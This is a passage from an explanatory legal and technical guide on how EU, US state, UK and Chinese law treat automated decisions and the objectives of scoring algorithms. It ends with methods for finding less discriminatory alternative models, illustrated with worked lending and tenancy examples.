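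The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If the refusal alone counted as the decision, only the lender would owe the borrower an explanation, and it would not know how the score worked. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

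The Court set no percentage for "strongly", but an investigator can measure how much a lender relies on scores by comparing them with its final decisions. The pymetrics scores would probably have met the test if employers had used them the same way in the EU, since recruiters seldom looked at low scorers. The Allegheny tool might not meet it, because staff did override it.

A nominal human check is not enough to avoid Article 22. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had little more than a symbolic role in deactivating drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud.

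Even a real human check may not help a borrower harmed by a badly chosen target. The reviewer will normally check whether her score is correct and, if it is, will likely refuse her again, even though the model predicts the wrong thing.

### What the organisation has to explain

People subject to such a decision are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth about €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The information that the agency later gave her suggested that her credit was good.

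The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data to reach that result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a description of every step would not meet this requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

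Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret, and the Court rejected this blanket rule. An organisation that claims secrecy must give the disputed material, which could include the algorithm's weights, to the regulator or the court. The regulator or court then balances both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

### What a refused borrower could learn

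Suppose a bank refuses a loan to anyone with a credit agency score below 560. The agency starts everyone at 500 points, adds 100 for people who have never missed a payment, adds 1 for each month at their current address and subtracts 40 for each credit application in the past year.

A borrower has missed no payments, has lived at her address for 20 months and has applied for credit twice in the past year. Her score is

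500 + 100 + 20 − (2 × 40) = 540

and the bank turns her down. Because the bank relies on the score, she can ask the agency to explain it, normally free of charge and within a month. The agency might say that she would have got the loan with one fewer application or with 20 more months at her address. If it also gives her the scores for those two cases, 580 and 560, she can work out that an application costs 40 points and a month at the same address is worth 1.

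| What she wants to know | Can she find out? |
| --- | --- |
| Her own data and score | Yes |
| Which facts about her mattered, and roughly how much | Yes |
| The exact weights | If a regulator or court orders it, or if she can work them out |
| What the score predicts | Probably |
| Why the agency chose that target, and what else it tried | Probably not |
| How the score treats different groups | No |

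The weights might lead her to suspect indirect discrimination by ethnic origin, because recent immigrants have had less time to build up months at one address. But her right of access covers only her own data. To find out whether the score disadvantages a group, she would have to pool her records with other people's or persuade a regulator to investigate.

She has a good argument that the agency must tell her the score's target, because nobody can understand a score without knowing what it estimates. The Court did not address this point directly. Knowing the target matters if the score predicts the lender's profit rather than the risk of default. Someone who always repays early may be a safe borrower but bring in little interest. If the agency listed only the facts that counted against her, she would not learn that the score was predicting profit.

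A new EU directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, is more help with this. Lenders must assess, in the borrower's interest, whether the borrower is likely to be able to repay, to prevent irresponsible lending and excessive debt. A lender that predicts only its own profit has not done this assessment. If the assessment is automated, the borrower can ask for a human explanation and a review.

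The directive also prohibits some discrimination outside work that the equality directives do not cover. Lenders may not discriminate against legal residents of the EU on any ground in the Charter of Fundamental Rights, including age and disability, although they may offer different terms for objective reasons.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The GDPR changes are not yet law, so the current Article 22 still applies.

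The Commission's text would replace the right in Article 22 not to be subject to such decisions with a list of cases in which a decision "may be based solely on automated processing". The three cases would be the same as now, except that an organisation could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

The campaign network EDRi (2026) objects that the Commission's text replaces a prohibition with a conditional permission. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, also says the Commission wants to move away from the general ban. The rewording may matter less than they fear, because an automated decision outside the three cases would still be unlawful. The change to the contract exception matters more. At present, a borrower can object that the bank did not need to automate her refusal because a loan officer could have assessed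 her. She would lose that argument under the Commission's text.

Member states negotiate their own version in the Council of the EU. Their first draft seemed to drop the restructuring of Article 22, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this. The Council's later draft of 22 June, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), kept the article worded as a right, but its preamble still accepted that an organisation may automate a decision that a human could make.

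That preamble adds that an organisation with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. A borrower could cite this against a target that requires more personal data than an equally effective alternative. The provision would help her less if the alternative's only advantage were a smaller disparity, since "intrusive" most naturally refers to privacy.

Too few member states supported the June draft, which left Ireland to continue the talks (Tar, 2026, *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support*). The member states agreed on a position on 21 October (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*). White's account, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers personal data, AI training and cookies but not Article 22. The exact wording is in the mandate, Council document 14756/2026. Whatever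 the mandate contains, the Commission's version remains under consideration until all three institutions agree.

Parliament has not yet decided on its position. Its camps still disagreed widely in early October, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects Parliament to decide in February 2027, and the three-way negotiations can start only after that.

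The right of access may also become weaker. The Commission wants organisations to be able to refuse a request from someone who abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A company could try to use this to refuse a rejected applicant who wants evidence for a discrimination claim. The June draft instead required the company to demonstrate an abusive intention, but its examples of abuse included requests made only to obtain compensation.

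Earlier that month, a note by the presidency of the Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), warned that making such refusals easier to prove would affect people's rights and depart from the Court's latest case law. *Datenmissbrauch am Arbeitsplatz könnte bald schwerer aufzudecken sein* (Turki, 2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the Commission's proposal as a whole weakens workers' data protection rights.

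A new article on AI could make it harder to question an algorithm's objective. According to Cornelißen, the October text would let organisations rely on legitimate interests when they develop or operate an AI system. Many already do, although the practice is legally disputed. The campaign group noyb says in *AI* (2026) that the article would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. If so, people could hardly ever argue that their rights outweigh the aim of an AI system.

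That reading is probably too strong. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the existing legal ground and the right to object would remain. But the concern is reasonable, and the presidency shared part of it. In a June note, it rejected a special article on AI, partly because such an article could prejudge how to balance the interests in individual cases.

### What the AI Act adds

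The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. It covers systems that infer their outputs from data or other inputs, but generally not programs that only apply rules written by people. Xenidis points out that such programs can also discriminate. The rule that iTutorGroup allegedly used to reject older applicants and a points system like the American detention tool would probably both fall outside the Act. The GDPR applies to both kinds of system.

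The ban on social scoring, in force since February 2025, is the part of the Act that deals most directly with a system's purpose. It covers AI that rates people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the rating leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. A council that ranked people for social housing by their parking fines would probably break this rule. The ban also applies if the treatment is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did, as when a family loses its benefits for a year because of a missed appointment. It binds companies as well as public bodies, but does not cover lawful assessments for a specific purpose, such as ordinary credit scoring.

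The AI Act classes many uses of AI as high-risk, including targeting job ads, filtering job applications, evaluating workers, marking students, deciding on public benefits, scoring people's creditworthiness, and setting prices for life and health insurance. The high-risk list does not include car insurance, ordinary shop prices, or systems that detect financial fraud.

Developers of high-risk systems, whom the Act calls providers, have several duties that bear on the objective.

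- Under Article 9, they must identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights and reduce them.
- Under Article 10, they must set out their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. The makers of the American hospital software would have had to write down that spending stood in for illness. Providers must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps against them.
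- Under Annex IV, their technical documentation must state what the system is "designed to optimise for", how much the different parameters matter, and the reasons for the main design choices.

An investigator will want the last of these, but providers do not have to publish it. Regulators can demand it, and equality bodies have a right to obtain documentation they need for their work. Public bodies, lenders, and life and health insurers must also assess how such systems affect fundamental rights before using them.

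Under the AI Act, people harmed by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even if a human made the final decision with the system's help. It would cover decisions by a recruiter who reads every application but also looks at the scores. The Act does not expressly require the explanation to include the system's target.

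Most of this does not apply yet. Member states gave final approval to amendments to the Act on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the amendments have been in force since July. Under the new dates in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, the high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed above and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems for the uses listed above, so it will probably be of little use before December 2027.

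Systems already on the market when the duties begin are largely exempt until someone significantly changes their design, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company may therefore lose the exemption by replacing a bad target with a better one.

### Must anyone justify the objective?

Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires a provider to prove that its objective is better than a less harmful one. Many duties under the AI Act depend on the system's "intended purpose", which the provider defines. Training data, for example, must be relevant and sufficiently representative for that purpose. If the intended purpose is to find punctual workers, accurate attendance logs are the right data. The provider must still look for discriminatory effects, but for most uses on the high-risk list it checks its own compliance.

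Critics say that European data law regulates procedure but not an algorithm's objective. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that people have much less control over what organisations infer about them than over the data they hand over. A 2014 Court of Justice ruling supports this view. It held that data protection law gave three applicants for Dutch residence permits access to their personal data but not to the legal analysis behind the decisions in their cases. Wachter and Mittelstadt propose that before organisations draw high-risk inferences, they should have to justify why the data are an acceptable basis and why the inference is relevant to the decision. This would come close to requiring them to justify an algorithm's objective.

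Defenders of the GDPR can reply that its principles of fairness and purpose limitation already cover an algorithm's objective. European regulators' guidance on data protection by design describes processing as unfair if it is unjustifiably detrimental or unlawfully discriminatory. It also tells organisations to check regularly that their algorithms work in line with their purposes and to correct any bias they find. The American hospital software, which predicted cost instead of need, would probably have failed that check.

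This reply works best when an organisation's purpose and target differ. An employer that tells applicants it selects for punctuality has specified its purpose and chosen a matching target. The applicants would then have to argue that their rights outweigh its interest in punctuality, or that rejecting people for where they live is unfair. *Mousse* shows that the Court will consider a risk of discrimination at that point. But none of the decisions in *Mousse*, SCHUFA, Dun & Bradstreet and Deliveroo rejected a company's aim. The company in *Mousse* was collecting information it did not need, and the other three cases were mainly about automation and explanations.

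Legislators can limit an algorithm's objective directly, as they did in the consumer credit directive and the ban on social scoring. Where they have not, equality law provides the stronger test, because a court can weigh the objective against the harm to a protected group. Data protection law and the AI Act can supply the evidence for a discrimination claim, including the provider's record of what it built the system to optimise.

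## Apply automated-decision rules in US states, the United Kingdom and China

Automated-decision laws in Colorado, California and the United Kingdom, like the GDPR, mostly regulate what an organisation tells people and whether a human reviews their case. Civil-rights rules in California and Illinois go further for hiring software. China bars sellers from using algorithms to charge customers unreasonably different prices.

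| Law | Which decisions count | What the person learns | Refusal or appeal | Limit on the objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colorado, from 1 January 2027 | Decisions on jobs, housing, credit and other essentials that software materially influences | That the deployer uses software and, after a bad result, what part it played | Human review, if commercially reasonable | None in this law |
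| California privacy rules, from 1 January 2027 | Decisions in similar fields with no real human involvement | How the software works, before use and on request | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions | None directly |
| California and Illinois employment rules | Job decisions in which software plays a part | In Illinois, that the employer uses AI | No new right | It must not cause unlawful discrimination |
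| UK | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | Human intervention and a chance to contest | None directly |
| China | Automated decisions that use personal data | An explanation, if the effect is major | Refusal of a purely automated decision, if the effect is major | No unreasonable differences in price |

### Colorado's repealed duty to prevent discrimination

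Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). The Act defined this discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact. Deployers also needed a risk-management programme and a yearly assessment of each system, covering its purpose and risk of discrimination. An employer using a punctuality model would have had to check its effect on protected groups before anyone sued. The employer might still have kept punctuality as the model's target, because the Act covered only disparities that were already unlawful.

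None of this ever took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with reservations, including that it regulated results regardless of intent. Businesses criticised its broad risk-management and assessment duties, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. Legislators had been trying to revise the Act since its signing, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. They postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026.

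In April 2026 xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued to stop the Act. Attorney General Phil Weiser then said he would not enforce it that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein. On 27 April a federal court issued a temporary restraining order against enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

The Trump administration also opposed the 2024 Act. In an executive order of December 2025, it argued that banning algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results. That concern is reasonable if the only way to narrow a gap is to alter correct predictions. But an employer can also change what the model predicts, and a model that predicts graded work need not produce more false results than one that predicts punctuality. A federal proposal of July 2026 singled out the Colorado ban two months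 after its repeal (Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

### What Colorado keeps

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, omits the duty of reasonable care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments, as the law firm Davis Polk notes.

| | 2024 Act | SB 26-189 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | No new duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
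| Yearly impact assessment | Yes | No |
| Notice before the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of a bad result | The principal reasons | The decision and the software's role in it, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes, but not of opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

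Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation was knowing or repeated.

The law covers software that processes personal data and produces a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output for use in a decision. The software need not have learned from data, so the law could cover a hand-written rule like the one iTutorGroup allegedly used. But it excludes several kinds of system with objectives that can cause discrimination. Advertising, including the delivery of job ads, is exempt, and so is fraud prevention. Hospitals and health insurers are exempt from most of the law except when they act as employers, so most of it would not apply to a care programme that picked patients by predicted cost. Insurers that comply with a separate Colorado law against unfair discrimination by predictive models count as complying with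 this one.

Developers must tell deployers the software's purpose, the kinds of data they trained it on and its known limitations. The law does not expressly require them to state the target variable. Developers must also keep version numbers and change logs for three years.

SB 26-189 gives individuals no new right to sue, but it helps those who sue under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. In those suits, a court must divide fault between developer and deployer according to what each did. For a system like pymetrics', the court could ask how much of a disparity came from the employer's choice of model employees and how much from the developer's choice of games. Developers and deployers generally cannot use a contract to shift liability for their own part in the discrimination to each other. Complying with SB 26-189 is not a defence to a discrimination claim.

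### The draft rules and the lawsuit

The attorney general has to adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. He published a first draft on 11 August 2026 and an interim draft on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October.

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would restore the duty to give the principal reasons for an unfavorable result. Citing "internal standards" would not be specific enough. If a score was a principal reason, the deployer would have to disclose it. The draft's example also names what the score predicts: a landlord who doubles a deposit tells the tenant that she scored 82 out of 100 for the likelihood of damaging the property. A deployer that cannot explain how its software influenced a decision would be breaking the law. Seyfarth warned that the rules may demand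 significantly more from companies than the statutes alone suggest.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objects to much of this. Commenting for the Chamber on the October draft, Crenshaw (2026) says that scores should stay confidential because people could use them to reverse-engineer a model. The European borrower's two extra scores showed that this is possible, but a person who does not know her score can hardly tell whether it affected the decision.

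Crenshaw also objects to the October draft's presumption about when software "materially influences" a decision. The draft presumes influence if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision matched it. He argues that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer may reach the same result independently. His point is fair, but the company can rebut the presumption by showing that someone independently reviewed substantial information. Without a presumption, the applicant would have to prove what a recruiter was thinking.

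Business groups also asked for more time (Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*), while the privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations urged stronger rules. The October draft kept the January start. Weiser's office said it would at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this promise is not binding. That focus would also do little for people harmed by a badly chosen target, because few companies choose one in order to do harm.

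The lawsuit makes the new law's start date somewhat uncertain. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) warned in May that the case could delay the law. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported on 8 October that the case was continuing and enforcement was suspended. But xAI had challenged the 2024 Act, whose central duty of care has since been removed. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives the new law's start date as 1 January 2027 and does not mention the case.

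### California's privacy rules

California's rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act also become binding on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover fewer organisations and fewer decisions than Colorado's. They apply only to a business that has annual revenue of about $28 million or more, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. They also apply only when software replaces human judgement. A decision is not covered if a reviewer understands the output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision.

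People whom the rules do cover have more rights than they would in Colorado. Before using the software, the business must explain how it works, what data affect the output and what happens to people who opt out. Afterwards, a person can ask what specific purpose the business used the software for, how it processed her information and what it produced. The business must either let her opt out or let her appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

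The exception for hiring and admissions comes closest to a test of an algorithm's objective. An employer does not have to offer an opt-out if it uses the software only to assess people's ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A model that predicts who will stay for years does not assess ability, so an employer that used it could not rely on this exception.

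Businesses must also carry out a risk assessment that states the purpose in specific terms and describes the software's logic and assumptions. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit data uses whose privacy risks outweigh their benefits, but the rules leave that judgement to the business.

### One refused tenant in two states

Suppose a property company wants tenants who pay their rent. Its software predicts from each application form whether the applicant will pay by the first of every month. Federal disability benefits often arrive on the second, third or fourth Wednesday of the month. A woman who lives on these benefits has always paid her rent in full the day after they arrive. The company rejects her because she scores 41, below the threshold of 50.

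| Who refuses her | Colorado | California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A company with $40 million in revenue, by software alone | Covered | Covered |
| The same company, after a trained employee with authority to overrule the score studies her file and agrees with it | Probably covered | Not covered |
| A landlord with ten flats, by software alone | Covered | Probably not covered |
| A bank from which she wants a loan, by software alone | Covered | Mostly exempt |

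The last row differs because California's privacy law exempts personal information that banks collect under federal financial privacy law. Colorado's law applies to various data sets that California exempts (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). A Colorado bank that refuses credit can include the state's disclosures in the notice that federal law already requires. California also exempts much of the use of credit reports, so the tenant might have fewer rights there if the landlord had bought her score from a credit agency.

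In Colorado, the company has 30 days to tell her what part the software played. Under the August draft, it would also have to give her the score and the reasons for it. She has nothing to correct because the payment dates are accurate, but she can ask for a human review. The draft presumes that a review is commercially reasonable when someone loses housing, and the company would have 45 days to complete it.

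Whether the review helps her depends on what counts as a malfunction. The draft says that if the software may have considered the wrong factors, the reviewer should probably look at the evidence she provides, which would show that she always pays. But in another example, a shop refuses someone a credit card, and the review ends once the reviewer confirms that the software worked as intended. The property company could also say that its software worked as intended, because it predicted late payment correctly.

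She has a good answer in the statute, which requires the reviewer to consider relevant evidence and not to default to the software's output. Crenshaw's summary leaves out both requirements, saying the statute only requires a trained person with authority to override the decision.

In California, if the software decided alone, the company would have to tell her before the decision and let her opt out or appeal. She would not have these rights if the employee studied her file. Neither state's rules would require the company to stop predicting payment by the first of the month, but what she learns could support a disability discrimination claim under housing law.

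### Employment rules in California and Illinois

The California Civil Rights Council's rules under the state's employment discrimination law have covered automated systems since 1 October 2025. They apply even if the software only helps a human decide, and they cover software that directs job ads to particular groups, although the privacy rules exclude advertising. Employers may not use a system or selection criterion that unlawfully discriminates, and they must keep related records for four years. In a lawsuit, a court can consider whether and how well the employer tested for bias, and what it did about the results. An employer that found a less harmful target and ignored it would therefore have a weak defense.

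Since 1 January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in hiring, promotion, dismissal and similar decisions if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group. Employers must also tell workers that they use AI for these purposes, and they may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. Workers do not have to prove intent and can eventually sue, which matters more now that federal agencies have stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules.

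A model that predicts punctuality could still reject people with long commutes without using zip codes. The ban on discriminatory effects is therefore more useful than a rule against using zip codes, because it applies whatever the model's inputs are.

### The United Kingdom

Until 5 February 2026, British law had the same general ban on solely automated decisions as Article 22 of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lifted this ban for most decisions. An organisation may now automate them if it has an ordinary lawful basis for using the data and provides safeguards. It must give the person information about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and arrange human intervention if they ask.

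For example, a lender can now rely on its legitimate interests to automate a decision, without showing that automation was necessary to enter into the contract. It must still weigh those interests against the borrower's. The stricter approach still applies to decisions based wholly or partly on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

It is unclear whether a strong proxy feature triggers the stricter rules. Under a 2022 EU ruling, sensitive data include facts that someone can deduce, but the ruling came after Brexit, so it does not bind British courts.

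A decision counts as automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that means. The change makes little difference to a borrower who would have contested the refusal anyway, but one who does not suspect a problem loses more, because the old rule restricted the lender whether or not she complained. The Act does not cover whether the lender should be predicting profit instead of repayment, so to challenge that choice she would need the Equality Act or the general duty to use data fairly.

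### China's limit on price discrimination

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires automated decisions to be transparent and to produce fair results. It forbids unreasonable differences in price or other terms between individuals. If a decision has a major effect on someone's rights, they can demand an explanation, and they can refuse the decision if software alone made it. People can also refuse personalised marketing.

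China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, forbid sellers from using customers' preferences or buying habits to impose unreasonable differences in price. This limits algorithms that maximise profit by charging a careful shopper $15 and a less price-sensitive one $20. The rules also forbid algorithms that induce addiction or excessive spending, which restricts systems that maximise clicks or time online.

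Neither law defines "unreasonable". China's 2021 competition guidelines for online platforms suggest some acceptable reasons, including a limited offer for new customers, but they address companies that dominate a market. A clearer consumer regulation, in force since July 2024, bars businesses from charging different prices for the same product on the same terms without the customer's knowledge. A seller could therefore argue that openly announced price differences are lawful.

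In November 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies began a campaign against abuses of algorithms. They told platforms to check their own systems and not to charge users different prices for the same goods based on age, occupation or spending level. Fines under the recommendation rules are at most 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000), but serious breaches of the Personal Information Protection Law can cost a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual turnover.

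A Chinese customer charged $20 can complain without belonging to a protected group or calculating any averages, which she could not do under most discrimination laws in the United States and Europe. But the price rules cover only differences in what customers are charged, so they would offer no remedy if a seller charged everyone the same and its delivery software kept avoiding the districts where one ethnic group lives.

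## Repair the objective within the law

An organisation that finds a disparity can respond by deleting one line of code, abandoning the software, or doing something in between. Larger changes usually cost more, but a small one may leave the cause of the disparity in place.

### From deleting a rule to dropping the software

Deleting a rule or an input is a simple fix when that rule or input does the harm by itself, as iTutorGroup's alleged age limits did, but it fails when the remaining inputs carry the same information. Isley and colleagues found that removing names, pronouns and other signs of gender from applications can leave enough traces for a model that reads text to infer gender. They had more success when a language model scored each application on hundreds of criteria based on experts' judgement, such as coursework, grades and work experience, and the predictions used those scores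 instead of the text. Disparities shrank and the selected students were better on the researchers' measures, though the experiment used artificially added bias.

Moving the threshold is nearly as easy, and the cost is simple to calculate. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) gives the rule of thumb that a lender needs three good loans to make up for one default. Such a lender earns most by approving everyone with at least a 75% chance of repaying. If a good loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $3,000, lending to a borrower with a 70% chance of repaying loses $200 on average (0.7 × $1,000 − 0.3 × $3,000). Lowering the threshold despite that loss may narrow a gap between groups if one group has many people just below the old threshold. It will not help much if the score measures the wrong thing. In the care programme,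 one group had to be sicker than the other to get in, wherever the threshold was.

Changing the target deals directly with the cause of the discrimination. But to do this, the organisation often needs data it never collected, such as blood tests or work graded without names, and it may have to wait a year or more for outcomes. The repair fails if the new measure is biased too, for instance because the graders can tell whose work they are reading.

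An organisation with several legitimate aims can combine targets, as the maker of the hospital software did with health and cost. Suppose an employer scores applicants from 0 to 1 on predicted quality of work and on predicted punctuality. One applicant gets 0.8 and 0.3, another 0.6 and 0.7. The first ranks higher only if punctuality has less than a third of the total weight. The employer has to choose that weight, and the choice may be hard to defend if the only reason for it is that it produced the desired ranking. Combining a biased target with a sound one reduces the bias but does not remove it.

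A fairness constraint leaves the target unchanged but requires the training program to keep some gap between groups below a limit. Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, warn that a fairness measure can stop being a good measure once a program optimises for it. In one of their examples, a model selects patients for a preventive treatment with severe side effects. If the groups are not equally at risk, selecting the same share of each will expose some healthy people to the side effects or leave some sick people untreated. Loans pose a similar problem, because a loan harms a borrower who cannot repay it.

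A program can also meet a constraint by making people worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. The punctuality model recommended 60 trainees from group A and 36 from group B. Cutting group A to 36 would equalize the two groups' selection rates, but 24 people would lose their recommendation and nobody would gain one. Even if the company took more people from group B instead, the model would still pick them by punctuality.

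The last resort is to stop automating the decision. This takes staff time, and it helps only if people decide more fairly than the software did. Amsterdam lost little when it abandoned its fraud model, which had done no better than caseworkers. But Kleinberg and colleagues cite research estimating that an algorithm could let New York judges who decide bail jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime, and that Black and Hispanic defendants would benefit most.

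### How to search for a less discriminatory alternative

In American disparate-impact cases, liability can depend on whether another model would have served the organisation as well with a smaller disparity. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that such a model almost always exists. Retraining a model with a different random starting point or a different sample of the records often produces one that is just as accurate but makes different predictions for some individuals, which researchers call model multiplicity. These differences can change how many people the model selects from each group.

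A developer interested only in accuracy is unlikely to find a fairer model by chance. Black and colleagues therefore want the law to require organisations to search for one before they use a system. Rejected applicants seldom have the data or computing power to do the search themselves.

A lender could search in five steps.

1. Fix the legitimate purpose and a measure of it, such as the share of borrowers who repay. The lender should also decide how much performance it would give up. If it waits until it has seen the results, it can define its aim so that only the current model qualifies.
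2. Train many models. The lender can vary the random start, the sample, the inputs and the target. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends comparing different kinds of model too, and uses mortgage lending as its example.
3. Plot each model's performance against its disparity, using records on which it did not train.
4. Choose the model with the smallest disparity among those that perform well enough, and check it on a further set of records.
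5. Document the models considered, the reason for the choice and the reason for stopping. Black and colleagues would have the organisation search again whenever it retrains the model or the disparity changes.

Suppose the lender tests four models on 1,000 past borrowers, 500 from each group, and each model may approve 500 of them.

| Model | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Selection-rate ratio | Approved people who repaid | Profit |
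| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current | 300 | 200 | 0.67 | 460 | $340,000 |
| First alternative | 290 | 210 | 0.72 | 462 | $348,000 |
| Second alternative | 270 | 230 | 0.85 | 457 | $328,000 |
| Third alternative | 255 | 245 | 0.96 | 440 | $260,000 |

The first alternative is better on every measure, so the lender has no good reason to keep the current model. The second is a harder choice because it earns the lender 3.5% less. Its repayment rate is only 0.6 percentage points lower, but each default wipes out the profit on three good loans.

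*Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports several working rules for such cases. Some accept an alternative if its performance is within one or two percentage points of the current model's, or within that model's margin of error. Another accepts a somewhat less accurate alternative if it still beats an earlier version the institution used. The second alternative would pass the percentage-point test, though a lender that measures performance in dollars might still object.

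Official guidance has not settled how much extra an organisation must pay for a less discriminatory alternative. HUD said in 2020 that an alternative must not impose materially greater costs, but in 2023 it said that some extra cost does not rule an alternative out. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) reports that HUD proposed in 2026 to withdraw its recognition of disparate-impact liability.

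The table also has a selection problem, because the lender knows who repaid only among people it approved. Liu and colleagues partly address this by showing how to build a single alternative algorithm that is more accurate for both groups without widening the gap in selection rates. Their method applies when the existing algorithm is inefficient whatever the missing outcomes are.

### How far a search can reach

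Defendants may argue that a disparity is the unavoidable price of accuracy when the groups differ. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, prove that this holds only above a certain level of performance. They define a model's utility as the share of suitable people it selects, minus λ times the share of unsuitable people it selects, where λ is the relative weight of the second mistake. If group 1 has the higher base rate, a selection with no disparity and no loss of utility exists whenever the current model's utility is at most

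1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ the numbers of suitable and unsuitable people, and b₁ and b₂ the groups' base rates.

An earlier example had two groups of 200, in which half of group A and a quarter of group B were suitable. With λ = 1, the limit on utility is 1 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.8. The model selected 120 of the 150 suitable people (0.80) and 30 of the 250 unsuitable ones (0.12), so its utility was 0.80 − 0.12 = 0.68. Someone who knew every outcome could reach that limit by selecting all 150 suitable people, plus 50 unsuitable people from group B, for a total of 100 from each group.

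No real model predicts every outcome correctly, and Laufer and colleagues accept that a usable one may not reach this point. Their proof shows that the disparity isn't mathematically necessary, but it doesn't provide a better model. They also prove that finding the least discriminatory selection is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. With full information about the population, however, a developer can efficiently get as close to that selection as required. A defendant therefore can't excuse a large avoidable gap by arguing that the exact optimum is too hard to find.

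Gillis and colleagues wrote a program that finds the least discriminatory linear model (one that adds up weighted inputs) or shows that no linear model would reduce the disparity. The alternative must refuse no more good borrowers and approve no more bad ones than the current model does. A rule about overall accuracy would be looser, because it would let a model make fewer mistakes of one kind but more of the other, at the lender's expense.

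Eighteen audits on three public datasets each found an alternative model, though the audits of more complex current models allowed half a percentage point of slack. In one audit, the current model's rate of wrongly refusing good borrowers differed by 13.9 percentage points between people with thin credit files and everyone else. The alternative cut that gap to 3.3 points and made fewer mistakes of both kinds. The gains held on new data in 15 of the 18 audits. But on the income dataset, where the gaps were already small, five of the six gains were under one point.

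Laufer and colleagues used a cruder search. They trained about 100 similar models, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of records, and tested that model on another set. On a large income dataset, the chosen model's gap was 0.6 to 4.5 points smaller than the average model's. They found no significant improvement on a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, which had little disparity to remove.

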